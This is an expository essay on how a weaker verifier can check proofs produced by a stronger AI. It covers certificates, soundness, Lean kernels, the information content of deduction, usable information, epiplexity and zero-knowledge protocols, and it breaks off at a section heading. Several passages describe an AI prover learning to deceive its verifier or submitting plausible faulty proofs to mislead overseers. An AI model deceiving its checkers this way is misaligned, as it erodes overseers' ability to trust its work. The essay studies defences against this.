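# Checking proofs written by a stronger AI: what doubt a weak verifier removes and what it learns

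## Proofs, provers and verifiers

A proof is an argument that leads from accepted premises to a conclusion by steps that a reader can check one at a time. Finding a proof may take years and unusual talent, but checking one usually takes much less of both, because the reader can confirm most steps just by applying a known rule. Computer scientists call the party that produces a proof the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The verifier does not trust the prover, which may be far more capable.

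The prover is increasingly an AI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company also wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a program check every inference. Very few people who might want to build on such a result could have found it themselves. The rest are in the position of an overseer, a person or institution that must decide something based on a verifier's result.

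### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

In 1644 Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers he believed were prime. The list wrongly included 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) retells how Frank Nelson Cole demonstrated the error to the American Mathematical Society in 1903. Without speaking, Cole worked out the number on the blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same answer. Within minutes, a large audience had no doubt left. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole told the mathematician E. T. Bell in 1911 that the search had taken him "three years of Sundays".

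The difference comes from the search. Someone who divides 2^67 − 1 by one prime after another must try more than ten million primes before reaching the factor 193,707,721. Cole used better methods, but his search still took many Sundays. Someone who already has the two factors can check them with a single multiplication. Information that makes a check this easy is called a certificate.

A composite number's smaller factors serve as a certificate that it is composite. A prime has no such factors to show, so it is less obvious how to certify one, but Pratt found a way. To certify a prime p, the prover supplies a number x such that x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p, while x^((p−1)/q) leaves some other remainder for every prime q that divides p − 1. Take p = 7 and x = 3. Then 3^6 = 729, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 7. The primes that divide 6 are 2 and 3, so the verifier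 also checks 3^3 and 3^2, which leave 6 and 2. The first six powers of 3 therefore leave six different remainders, which can happen only if 7 is prime. The verifier must also know that 2 and 3 are prime, so the full certificate includes smaller certificates for them. Pratt proved that the full certificate is short, with at most about 4 log₂ p lines. A hundred-digit prime needs fewer than 1,330 lines, and Pratt's own nine-digit example, 474,397,531, takes 23.

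Nobody has proved that checking an answer must be faster than finding one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists expect that NP contains problems outside P. The gap that lets a weak party check a strong one therefore rests on long experience and this unproven conjecture. A true statement also need not have a short proof, and when it has none, the prover's strength doesn't help a verifier with little time.

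### Soundness and completeness

A quick check is useless if false statements pass it. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) set three requirements for an efficient theorem-proving procedure. It should be possible to prove a true theorem, it should be impossible to prove a false one, and the verifier should be able to check the proof efficiently, however long the prover took to find it.

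Two of these demands are called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true statement. Soundness means that the verifier never accepts a false statement, or does so only with a small stated probability. Pratt's certificates have both properties with no margin of error, since every prime has a certificate and no composite number does.

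Goldwasser and colleagues allowed the verifier to toss coins and question the prover, which makes its verdict probabilistic. If a false statement survives one round of questioning with probability at most 1/2, it survives twenty independent rounds with probability below one in a million. The verifier can lower this probability further by running more rounds.

Completeness requires only one capable and honest prover, whereas soundness must hold against every prover, including one with unlimited computing power. The verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. This makes the theory attractive to anyone who oversees a stronger AI, because a sound check does not get weaker as the prover gets more capable, provided that the verifier actually carries out the procedure. The verifier learns little from a rejection, since the statement may be false or the prover may just have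 failed to find a proof.

Machine-learning researchers use the same vocabulary. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks. The verifier learned to give correct answers, while the more powerful prover learned to make the verifier answer "yes", whatever the truth was. When the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign, the prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. The definition of soundness would lead one to expect this failure, because practice with honest provers gives a verifier no reason to learn how to resist a dishonest one. The tasks were small,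 and nobody proved the trained networks sound.

### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose. They leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and they count on referees to notice when a step that looks easy is false. No mathematician can check every result that their work depends on, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck".

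A formal proof is written in a language that lets a program check every inference. No step can be left for the reader to fill in, so formal proofs are long and tedious to write by hand. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and then checks them. The user enters the theorem in Lean's language, as a formal statement, and usually builds the proof with tactics, small programs that fill in steps automatically. Whether or not the user wrote the proof with tactics, Lean converts it into one long expression, the proof term, and passes that to the kernel for checking.

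The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects formal proofs, and according to the Lean manual it does nothing else. A faulty tactic or a devious AI may produce a bad proof term, but the kernel should reject it, so the user does not need to trust the tactic or the AI. The user does need to trust the kernel, and its small size makes that easier because other people can write a second one and compare the results. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a complete alternative kernel that runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics.

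If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement has a valid proof, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns users to keep the question of whether the proof is valid separate from the question of what the statement means. It also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code written to trick the user, and recommends stricter checks for them. The kernel also doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, gave the Simons Foundation a trivial example, that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

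### Two ways to show that 91 is not prime

The number 91 looks prime to many people, and it is not. One certificate consists of its factors: 7 × 13 = 91.

Another certificate that 91 is not prime uses a remainder. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is a prime other than 2, then 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. If 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91. A verifier can find the actual remainder without writing out 2^90, which has 28 digits. Since 2^12 is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, it leaves remainder 1. Since 90 is 7 × 12 + 6, 2^90 leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 64. The remainder is not 1, so 91 is not prime.

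Both certificates are sound, because a prime has no such factors and an odd prime always leaves remainder 1. But the remainder test can only prove that a number is composite. With 3 in place of 2, 3^6 = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, so 3^90 leaves remainder 1, just as it would if 91 were prime. Composite numbers that pass in this way are called pseudoprimes. Because they exist, passing Fermat's test is evidence that a number is prime but never a proof, as *Pratt Primality Certificates* (2023) explains.

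The choice of certificate hardly matters for 91, whose factors anyone can find in a minute, but it matters a great deal for a number with several hundred digits. A computer can still work out the remainder in a moment, by repeated squaring, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. Mersenne's number, 2^67 − 1, was a similar case. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, by a method that produced no factor, and mathematicians did not know its factors for another 27 years.

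A check of this kind might give the verifier three things. The first is the bare "yes" or "no" verdict, in this case that 91 is composite. Both certificates provide it equally well.

A check may also give the verifier usable content, which is anything beyond the verdict that it can use afterwards, such as an example, an intermediate result or a method. The factors 7 and 13 are usable content because a person can use them to reduce the fraction 35/91 to 5/13 or seat 91 guests in seven equal rows. The number 64 does not help with either task. Goldwasser and colleagues made the same observation about logical formulas: the obvious way to prove that a formula can be true is to show an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it true, and the verifier then learns the assignment itself, not only that one exists.

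Finally, a check may help the verifier understand why the statement holds. Seven rows of thirteen dots show at a glance why 91 is composite. The remainder calculation does not, and a person can do it correctly without knowing why a remainder of 64 means that 91 is not prime. The proof of Fermat's theorem gives the reason. For an odd prime p, doubling each number from 1 to p − 1 and taking remainders on division by p gives the same numbers in a different order. The product of the doubled numbers therefore leaves the same remainder as the product of the originals, and cancelling the common product leaves 2^(p−1) with remainder 1. We can cancel because a prime p does not divide that product. This step fails for 91, because the numbers from 1 to 90 include 7 and 13, whose product is 91.

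Someone who has followed that argument understands why the remainder test works, but this understanding does not help them find the factors of the next large number that fails it. People can also gain usable content without understanding. Cole's audience learned both factors of 2^67 − 1 but got no explanation of why that number is composite when 2^61 − 1 is prime.

### Why it matters to an overseer which of these a check gives

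Sometimes an overseer needs only the verdict. A mathematician who wants to use a lemma only has to know that it is true. But knowing that a number is composite doesn't help someone who needs its factors, and the security of some widely used encryption depends on this, because everybody knows that a certain public number is composite but only its owner knows the factors. Understanding matters most when the overseer has to go beyond the exact statement that was proved, for instance to judge whether a theorem about a simplified model of a machine has any bearing on the machine itself.

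A stronger AI makes these differences harder to ignore because it can produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. In November 2026, specialists took a day to certify a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. No human yet fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In other procedures, the verifier examines only a small part of the argument, as in debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The prover also tends to choose the certificate. An AI that knows a number's factors can send the remainder instead, and the check will be just as sound.

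Residual uncertainty is the doubt about a claim that remains at a given point. Once a person has worked through the remainder certificate, their only residual uncertainty about whether 91 is prime is the chance of an arithmetic slip, but they are almost as unsure as before about which numbers divide 91. An overseer with a machine-checked proof from an AI may be in a similar position, confident of the formal statement but unsure of much that they hoped the proof would settle. When a weak verifier confirms, one routine step after another, a proof that it could never have found, how much doubt does the check remove, and about which claim? Does the overseer learn anything from those steps except that the statement has a proof?

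## Whether a chain of routine steps carries information

An old argument in the philosophy of logic implies that the overseer learns nothing from those steps. In 1973 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the "scandal of deduction". C. D. Broad had already called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka thought the problem with deduction was just as disquieting.

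### The scandal of deduction

D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, trace the problem to a common way of defining information. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A statement carries information by ruling out possibilities.
2. The conclusion of a valid deduction rules out nothing that its premises did not already rule out.
3. Anyone who accepts the premises already has all the information in them.
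4. So a deduction gives nobody new information, and neither does checking one.

The usual measure of a statement's information is −log₂ of its probability, in bits. If someone draws a card from a full pack of 52, "It is a heart" has probability 1/4 and carries 2 bits, and "It is the queen of hearts" has probability 1/52 and carries 5.7 bits. The first statement follows from the second, and the 39 cards it rules out are among the 51 that the second rules out. A statement that holds in every possibility has probability 1 and carries 0 bits. Every theorem of logic is such a statement, including "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion" for any valid deduction.

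Measuring a statement's information by the possibilities it rules out works well for cards, but it makes a contradiction the most informative statement of all, because a contradiction rules out every possibility. Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed this in 1953 and accepted it, writing that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true". Floridi avoids the result by counting only true statements as information. This does not help with deduction, because theorems are true and still get 0 bits.

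The conclusion of a valid deduction rules out no possibility that the premises leave open. If it did, the premises could be true while the conclusion was false, and the deduction would not be valid.

The remaining assumption is that people have all the information in whatever they accept, but Mersenne accepted the rules of arithmetic and still believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. The philosopher Carl Hempel addressed such cases in 1945, arguing that a theorem can be "psychologically new" to someone who had not noticed what the axioms contained, although it adds nothing objectively. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* recounts that Hintikka thought this view turned mathematics into "intellectual psychoanalysis", with proofs as a treatment for mental blocks.

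Ludwig Wittgenstein had suggested that the difficulty lay in our notation, and that in a suitable one we could see what follows from what just by looking. Such a notation exists for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, and a reader can check whether any row makes the premises true and the conclusion false. But the table doubles in length with each extra statement. With 100 basic statements it has about 10^30 rows, and a computer reading a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years.

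Hintikka's own reply concerned first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic. No procedure can decide in every case whether one first-order statement follows from others, so on the traditional measure people cannot always find out how much information they have. He called such measures "well-nigh absurd" and proposed two measures in their place. Depth information is the traditional kind, which deduction never increases. Surface information is computable and can grow when a step brings a new individual into the argument, as when a geometer draws a line that the theorem does not mention. For propositional logic, though, Hintikka kept the traditional view, since a truth table always gives an answer eventually.

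D'Agostino and Floridi think that he conceded too much. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists expect, no fast method can decide every case of propositional validity either. They ask in what sense a conclusion can be "contained" in premises from which nobody can feasibly extract it. Floridi had defended the view that tautologies, which are true in every possible case, are uninformative. For example, someone who asks the time learns nothing from hearing that it is either 5 p.m. or not. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* objects that this example is too easy. If a tautology is hard enough, a person can't practically tell that the message was empty, and learning that a conclusion follows may change what they decide to do.

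This seems to be the right place to reject the argument, because an overseer can accept the axioms without knowing that the theorem follows from them. But hardness results concern infinite classes of problems, so they don't show how much anyone learns from one particular proof.

### One split, then routine steps

D'Agostino and Floridi also tried to find out where in a deduction the new information enters. Take this inference:

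- A or B.
- A implies C.
- B implies C.
- Therefore C.

For instance, the train is late or cancelled, and Ann will miss her meeting in either case, so she will miss it.

Some rules of logic use only facts that the reasoner already has. One can infer B from "A or B" and "not A", C from "A implies C" and A, and "not A" from "A implies C" and "not C". Each of these rules needs a second fact alongside the compound statement. Here nobody has said whether A, B or C is true, so the reasoner can't apply any of them.

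The reasoner can get unstuck by splitting on whether C holds, and every step after that is routine. If C is true, there is nothing left to show. If C is false, then "A implies C" gives "not A" and "B implies C" gives "not B". But "A or B" and "not A" give B, which contradicts "not B", so C cannot be false.

D'Agostino and Floridi call an assumption like "not C" virtual information, meaning information that the reasoner does not have but assumes temporarily and then gives up. They count an inference as uninformative if it needs no virtual information, and they measure the depth of any other inference by how many splits it must nest inside one another. The inference to C has depth 1. Each limit on depth gives a logic weaker than full propositional logic, but every valid propositional inference falls within some limit.

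On this account, the steps that a weak verifier confirms are exactly the uninformative ones, and the information lies in the choice of splits. A checker who is told where to split therefore seems to receive the informative part of the proof ready-made. This is an inference from the theory, not a claim made in it, but the theory's results on computing time support it. *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* (D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, 2013) shows that a computer can decide a depth-0 problem with n symbols in about n² steps, and a depth-k problem in about n^(k+2) steps if splits may use only formulas that occur in the problem. Someone who already has the splits need only do the depth-0 work in each of the 2^k branches. With 1,000 symbols and depth 3, this reduces the number of steps in the worst case by a factor of about a hundred million. The hint that makes this possible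 is at most about 70 bits long, since there are at most seven splits and it takes about 10 bits to pick each one from 1,000 candidates.

The small example shows a limit to this reasoning. The argument above splits on C, but D'Agostino and colleagues split on A, which works just as well. If A is true then C follows, and if A is false then B follows and so does C. Splitting on B also works. A checker who hears "split on C" therefore learns nothing from the choice of letter and needs only the idea of splitting. In a long proof the choice matters much more, but the checker still receives the result of the prover's search without the method, and may not know where to split next time.

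Depth is also a doubtful measure of how informative a proof is. Proving "A or not A" requires a split on A, which makes it deeper than some long chains of routine steps, yet it carries no information. D'Agostino and colleagues also prove that depth 1 is enough for all of propositional logic if a reasoner may split on any formula, including ones that appear nowhere in the problem. Mathematicians regularly use such outside formulas as lemmas. A prover who uses a lemma is in effect splitting on it, deriving a contradiction if it is false and the theorem if it is true. A good lemma can make a deep proof shallow, so a proof's depth depends partly on which lemmas the prover was allowed to use.

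### How many bits a verdict carries

If the overseer ignores the proof and looks only at the verdict, a verdict with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, called its surprisal. The average surprisal over the possible verdicts is the entropy, which is how much information the overseer can expect from the check before running it.

| Probability of acceptance before the check | Bits if accepted | Bits if rejected | Expected bits |
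|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit of information on average, however long the proof. The same limit applies to the verdict on the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as to the verdict on a one-page proof. A particular verdict can carry more than 1 bit if it is surprising, as when a program accepts a proof that the overseer gave a 1 per cent chance of passing.

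These figures depend on the overseer not already knowing the verdict. The text of a formal proof determines whether the kernel will accept it, so an ideal reasoner who had read the text would already know the verdict and gain 0 bits from it. The scandal of deduction applies to that reasoner. The overseer gains information only because working out the verdict takes effort that nobody has yet made.

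The same arithmetic shows how steps that each carry almost no information can add up. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the checker thinks each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others. Each step that passes carries only 0.0014 bits, but the chance that all of them pass is only 37 per cent, so finding that they all do carries 1.44 bits. The checker therefore has good reason to expect each step to hold, but also good reason to doubt the whole proof until it has checked every step.

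Only part of the information in a verdict on a proof may concern whether the theorem is true. Suppose an overseer thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false. The check is sound, and if the statement is true, the AI has a 20 per cent chance of finding a proof that passes. Acceptance would show that the statement is true, but it has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. Rejection would lower the probability that the statement is true from 50 per cent to 44. The verdict has an entropy of 0.47 bits, of which only 0.11 bits concern whether the theorem is true, and the rest concern whether this AI managed to prove it.

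### Usable information

A proof contains much more than its verdict, which may carry only one bit. To measure what else a weak verifier could learn from the proof, we need a definition of information that accounts for the verifier's limits.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. Under Claude Shannon's standard theory of information (1948), the messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But nobody without the key can use that information.

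Their definition describes the observer by a set V of prediction rules that it is able to use. Each rule takes an input x and assigns probabilities to the possible values of some target Y. The set must also let the observer ignore the input. The observer's uncertainty, H_V(Y|X), is the lowest average surprisal that any rule in V can achieve when it sees the input, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve without the input. The usable information is the difference:

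I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

This equals Shannon's measure if V contains every possible rule. With a smaller V, computation can increase usable information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. For example, decrypting a message makes its contents easier to use.

The definition also applies to proofs. Suppose half the statements an AI submits are true and have valid proofs, and the other half are false and have faulty ones. A weak verifier that sees only a statement can only guess whether it is true, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. With the proof, it can work out the answer, and its uncertainty falls to 0. The proof therefore provides 1 bit of usable information about whether the statement is true. An observer with unlimited computing power would gain none, because it could work out the answer without the proof.

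How much usable information a proof gives also depends on what the verifier wants to learn. For the product of two 300-digit primes, a Fermat remainder shows that the number is composite but gives a weak verifier almost no usable information about the smaller factor, whereas the factors give it nearly 1,000 bits. In the extreme case, a zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier but gives it nothing else it could use. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a version of this measure of usable information that counts only what an input adds to a baseline the observer already has. With the verdict as the baseline, it would measure what the rest of the proof adds for a given purpose.

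Researchers describe the gain in different ways. Xu and colleagues say that computation can "create usable information", whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says that processing only makes existing information more usable. This is the scandal of deduction again, except that the two sides agree on all the quantities and disagree only about how to use the word "information".

A more serious problem for an overseer is that usable information is an average over a known distribution of cases, so, unlike soundness, it isn't guaranteed against every prover. The average can't be negative, because the observer is free to ignore the input. But *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the pointwise version, which compares how well an observer predicts the right answer in a single case with and without the input, can be negative. Suppose a plausible but faulty proof raises a reader's confidence in a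 false statement from 50 to 90 per cent. The probability the reader gives to the right answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the proof is worth −2.3 bits. If a new prover sends more such proofs than the old one did, a reader who still judges proofs by the old rule may lose information on average too.

The definition also ignores the computation needed to find a good prediction rule. It limits only the time needed to apply one, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. For example, a very fast rule for a single fixed number just prints its factors, but nobody can write that rule down without factoring the number first.

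### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much structure a limited observer can learn from data, separately from how much of the data remains unpredictable. They called the first quantity epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second time-bounded entropy.

Let X be a random set of data and T a limit on computing time. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to such data, and generate samples of it, within that limit. A long program may predict the data well, and a short one may leave more of it unexplained. The best program P* is the one that minimises the sum of the two costs:

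length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P* in bits. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average surprisal that remains when P* predicts the data. Surprise accounting, a proposed way to score explanations, adds two similar quantities.

Pseudorandom numbers show why it matters to separate what an observer cannot predict from what it can learn. A generator can stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random one. The string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast observer, the string's time-bounded entropy, which measures the unpredictable part, is nearly the string's full length, while its epiplexity, which measures the learnable part, stays close to a small constant.

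Their main demonstration that computation can create structure uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They estimated epiplexity from how the models' errors changed during training. A slow fall over a long period means the model is learning structure, whereas errors that vanish at once or never fall mean there was little structure for it to learn.

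| Rule | What the models did | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Learned to predict the result almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept improving with more training | Medium | High |

The three rules are about equally simple and need the same amount of computation, so neither the length of a calculation nor the simplicity of its steps shows how much a limited observer can learn from the result. Long proofs may differ in the same way, even if a program could confirm each one line by line and return the same verdict. One proof might consist of millions of cases with no visible pattern, like the output of rule 30, while another reuses ideas that a reader could apply elsewhere.

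A second experiment bears more closely on the difference between checking and finding. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which a model could work out mechanically from the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that might have led to it. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it later did about as well on chess puzzles as models trained on the first order, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. By analogy, a verifier that only follows the prover's steps may learn less than one that has to reconstruct some of them. But the difference between the two orders disappeared when the models had little computing power, so a very weak verifier might gain nothing from reconstructing steps.

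Epiplexity describes what the best program within a time limit would contain, which may be far more than a particular reader learns. It also applies to a whole body of data and tends to grow with it, so it fits an overseer who studies thousands of an AI's proofs better than one who checks a single theorem. Finzi and colleagues warn that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task. The structure may also be incorrect. If an AI makes the same subtle mistake in every proof, that mistake is a regularity, and a model trained on the proofs could learn it.

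## How a verifier can be convinced and learn nothing else

People who follow a proof usually learn more than whether the statement is true, because the prover had to show them something. Goldwasser and colleagues asked how much of this extra content a proof has to contain. Some statements can be proved with none, so the verifier ends up almost certain that the statement is true but no better able to compute anything else.

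### Knowledge as what the verifier could not have computed

In the first version of their paper, from 1985, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed that a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation the receiver could not have done. Someone who receives a list of 100 coin tosses gets 100 bits of information by Shannon's measure but no knowledge, because they could have tossed 100 coins themselves.

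Their illustration is a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can sit at home and write the conversations they would have, with the same probabilities, there is no point in calling. If the reporter's attempt to write such a conversation has only a 1 in 4 chance of succeeding, the officer may reveal something, but at most 2 bits. In general, if the chance is 1 in 2^k, the officer reveals at most k bits. The knowledge complexity of a proof is this limit on what the verifier learns beyond the fact that the statement is true. If the limit is 0, the proof is called zero-knowledge.

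Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, gives an example in which the verifier clearly learns nothing except that the claim is true. The prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the relabelled network doesn't reveal which one the verifier chose, and the prover can only guess. A long run of right answers is therefore convincing, but the verifier learns from each answer only how its own coin landed, which it already knew.

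This works only if the verifier is honest. A dishonest verifier could send a third network it found elsewhere and learn which of the two that network matches, which might be very hard to work out alone. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore required that a verifier gain nothing even if it cheats, no matter what it knows before the exchange begins.

### Three colours and 100 edges

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), found a protocol that meets this requirement for a much harder kind of problem, three-colouring a graph. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines called edges. A three-colouring makes every point red, green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Anyone can check a colouring quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one.

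Suppose a prover claims to have a three-colouring of a graph with 100 edges. The two parties repeat these steps:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that, for instance, all the red points become blue, all the blue ones green and all the green ones red.
2. It puts the new colour of each point in a separate locked box, labels the boxes and sends them to the verifier without the keys.
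3. The verifier picks one of the 100 edges at random.
4. The prover sends the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
5. The verifier opens them and rejects the claim unless it finds two different colours.

If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one edge must fail the test however the prover fills the boxes. The verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking such an edge, so a cheating prover survives a round with probability at most 0.99. One round is weak evidence, but the probability of surviving 2,000 rounds is at most 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion. Goldreich and colleagues set the number of rounds at the square of the number of edges, here 10,000, which brings the probability below 1 in 10^43.

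After 2,000 rounds the verifier has probably opened the boxes at the ends of every edge, but it can't piece the colouring together because the prover shuffles the colours again in each round. A point that was red in round 5 and another that was red in round 6 may or may not have the same colour in the prover's original colouring. In each round the verifier sees one of six ordered pairs of colours, all equally likely. Over 2,000 rounds it receives about 5,200 bits of information in Shannon's sense but no knowledge, because it could have produced the same pairs itself by rolling a die.

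In practice the prover sends encrypted messages instead of boxes. It encrypts each colour together with random digits, and later opens a message by revealing both. The messages must be binding, so that the prover cannot change a colour after hearing which edge the verifier chose, and hiding, so that the verifier cannot read a colour before the prover reveals it. As Vadhan explains, the two properties cannot both hold against parties with unlimited computing power. In the scheme that Goldreich and colleagues use, the messages are binding however much computing power the prover has, because each one can be decrypted in only one way, but they are hiding only if the verifier cannot break the encryption.

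This protocol suits an overseer who is weaker than the prover, because no amount of computing power helps the AI cheat. Zero-knowledge arguments, by contrast, are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so they would be a poor choice for checking an AI whose abilities nobody can bound. The drawback of the safer protocol is that its secrecy may not last, since anyone who kept the messages from a single round and later broke the encryption could read the whole colouring.

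### The simulator

The argument about rolling a die assumes that the verifier picks edges at random. A cheating verifier might look at the encrypted messages and choose its edge by some clever rule. To show that this doesn't help, Goldreich and colleagues describe a simulator, a program that does not know any colouring but can produce a record of the exchange that looks just like a real one. It has a copy of the verifier's program, including whatever rule the verifier uses to cheat, and produces each round as follows:

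1. It guesses which edge the verifier will choose.
2. It puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that edge and junk in all the others.
3. It gives the boxes to the verifier's program and sees which edge the program chooses.
4. If the guess was right, it opens the two boxes and adds the round to the record.
5. If the guess was wrong, it deletes the attempt, returns the verifier's program to its state at the start of the round and tries again.

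The verifier's program cannot tell junk from colours without breaking the encryption, so its choice of edge can't depend noticeably on the simulator's guess. About one guess in 100 will be right, so the simulator needs roughly 200,000 attempts to produce a record of 2,000 rounds. A computer can do this quickly.

Suppose a verifier could use a real record to find a colouring quickly. It could then do the same with a record from the simulator, because a method that worked only on real records would tell the two kinds apart and so break the encryption. The verifier could therefore have found the colouring without the prover. The same reasoning applies to anything else the verifier might compute.

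A dishonest prover can't rely on the simulator's trick of filling most of the boxes with junk, because the trick works only if failed attempts can be deleted. A real prover has one chance in each round and can't erase a wrong answer from the verifier's record.

Any statement in NP, the class with quickly checkable certificates, can be translated into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. So if secure encryption exists, every such statement has a zero-knowledge proof. This includes the statement that a given theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) drew attention to this use. An AI could in principle convince a mathematician that it had a proof of a famous conjecture without revealing any of its lemmas.

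### Answering to other people

The simulator also shows why the verifier cannot convince a third party. Suppose the verifier gives a colleague the record of all 2,000 rounds. The simulator could have produced an equally good record without a colouring, even for a graph that has none. The verifier was convinced because it knew that it had picked the edges at random after the boxes arrived. Its colleague doesn't know that, and may suspect that the verifier and the prover agreed on the edges beforehand. An ordinary proof avoids this problem because the colleague can check a copy.

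An overseer who has to answer to a regulator, a board or a court may be rightly certain that the AI's claim is true and still have no record that would convince them. This is a serious drawback. They could take the overseer's word for it, or each run the protocol with their own random choices. The second option works only if the AI cooperates every time, which gives the AI some control over who gets to be convinced.

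In 1994 Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that a zero-knowledge proof, as Goldwasser and colleagues defined it, cannot consist of one message that anyone can check, as a written proof does. It needs both interaction and some chance of error. Cryptographers do use one-message versions, but these depend on a trusted setup, such as a random string that both parties believe nobody has tampered with.

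*Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) gets around the impossibility by weakening the definition's requirement that a simulator exist. The new definition requires only that nobody can give a reasonably short proof that no simulator exists. The proof must be within a chosen system of axioms, which can be ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics.

To show that a puzzle has a solution, the prover pairs it with a decoy, a second puzzle that has no solution, although ZFC has no short proof of that fact. The prover sends a one-message proof that at least one of the two puzzles has a solution, hiding which solution the prover knows. Since the decoy has none, the real puzzle must have one, so the proof is sound with no chance of error. If the decoy did have a solution, someone who knew it could act as a simulator by writing an indistinguishable message without being able to solve the real puzzle.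 Proving that there is no simulator therefore requires proving that the decoy has no solution, and that proof is too long to write down.

In fact there is no simulator. Ilango describes such a system as insecure in a way that nobody can prove, and argues that it is secure for nearly all practical purposes. Suppose the axioms gave a short proof that a simulator would keep the solution hidden, and a quick test then showed the solution leaking. Together, the proof and the test result would form a short proof that there is no simulator, and no such short proof exists. The new definition therefore protects against failures that a test can detect, which covers most of what cryptographers want from zero-knowledge proofs.

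The construction depends on three unproven assumptions:

- Computers that use random numbers are not fundamentally faster than computers that don't.
- One-message proofs exist that hide which of several possible solutions the prover used.
- No formal system of proof is optimal, so that for each one there is another with far shorter proofs of some statements.

The first two are standard in complexity theory and cryptography. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured the third in 1989. It resembles a finite version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

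The verifier can forward Ilango's message to anyone, and the recipient can check it without the prover. A cryptographer may see this as a drawback, because the prover can no longer deny having proved the statement. An overseer would probably welcome it, because they could show a regulator that a solution exists without either of them seeing the solution.

### Keeping the verdict and destroying the proof

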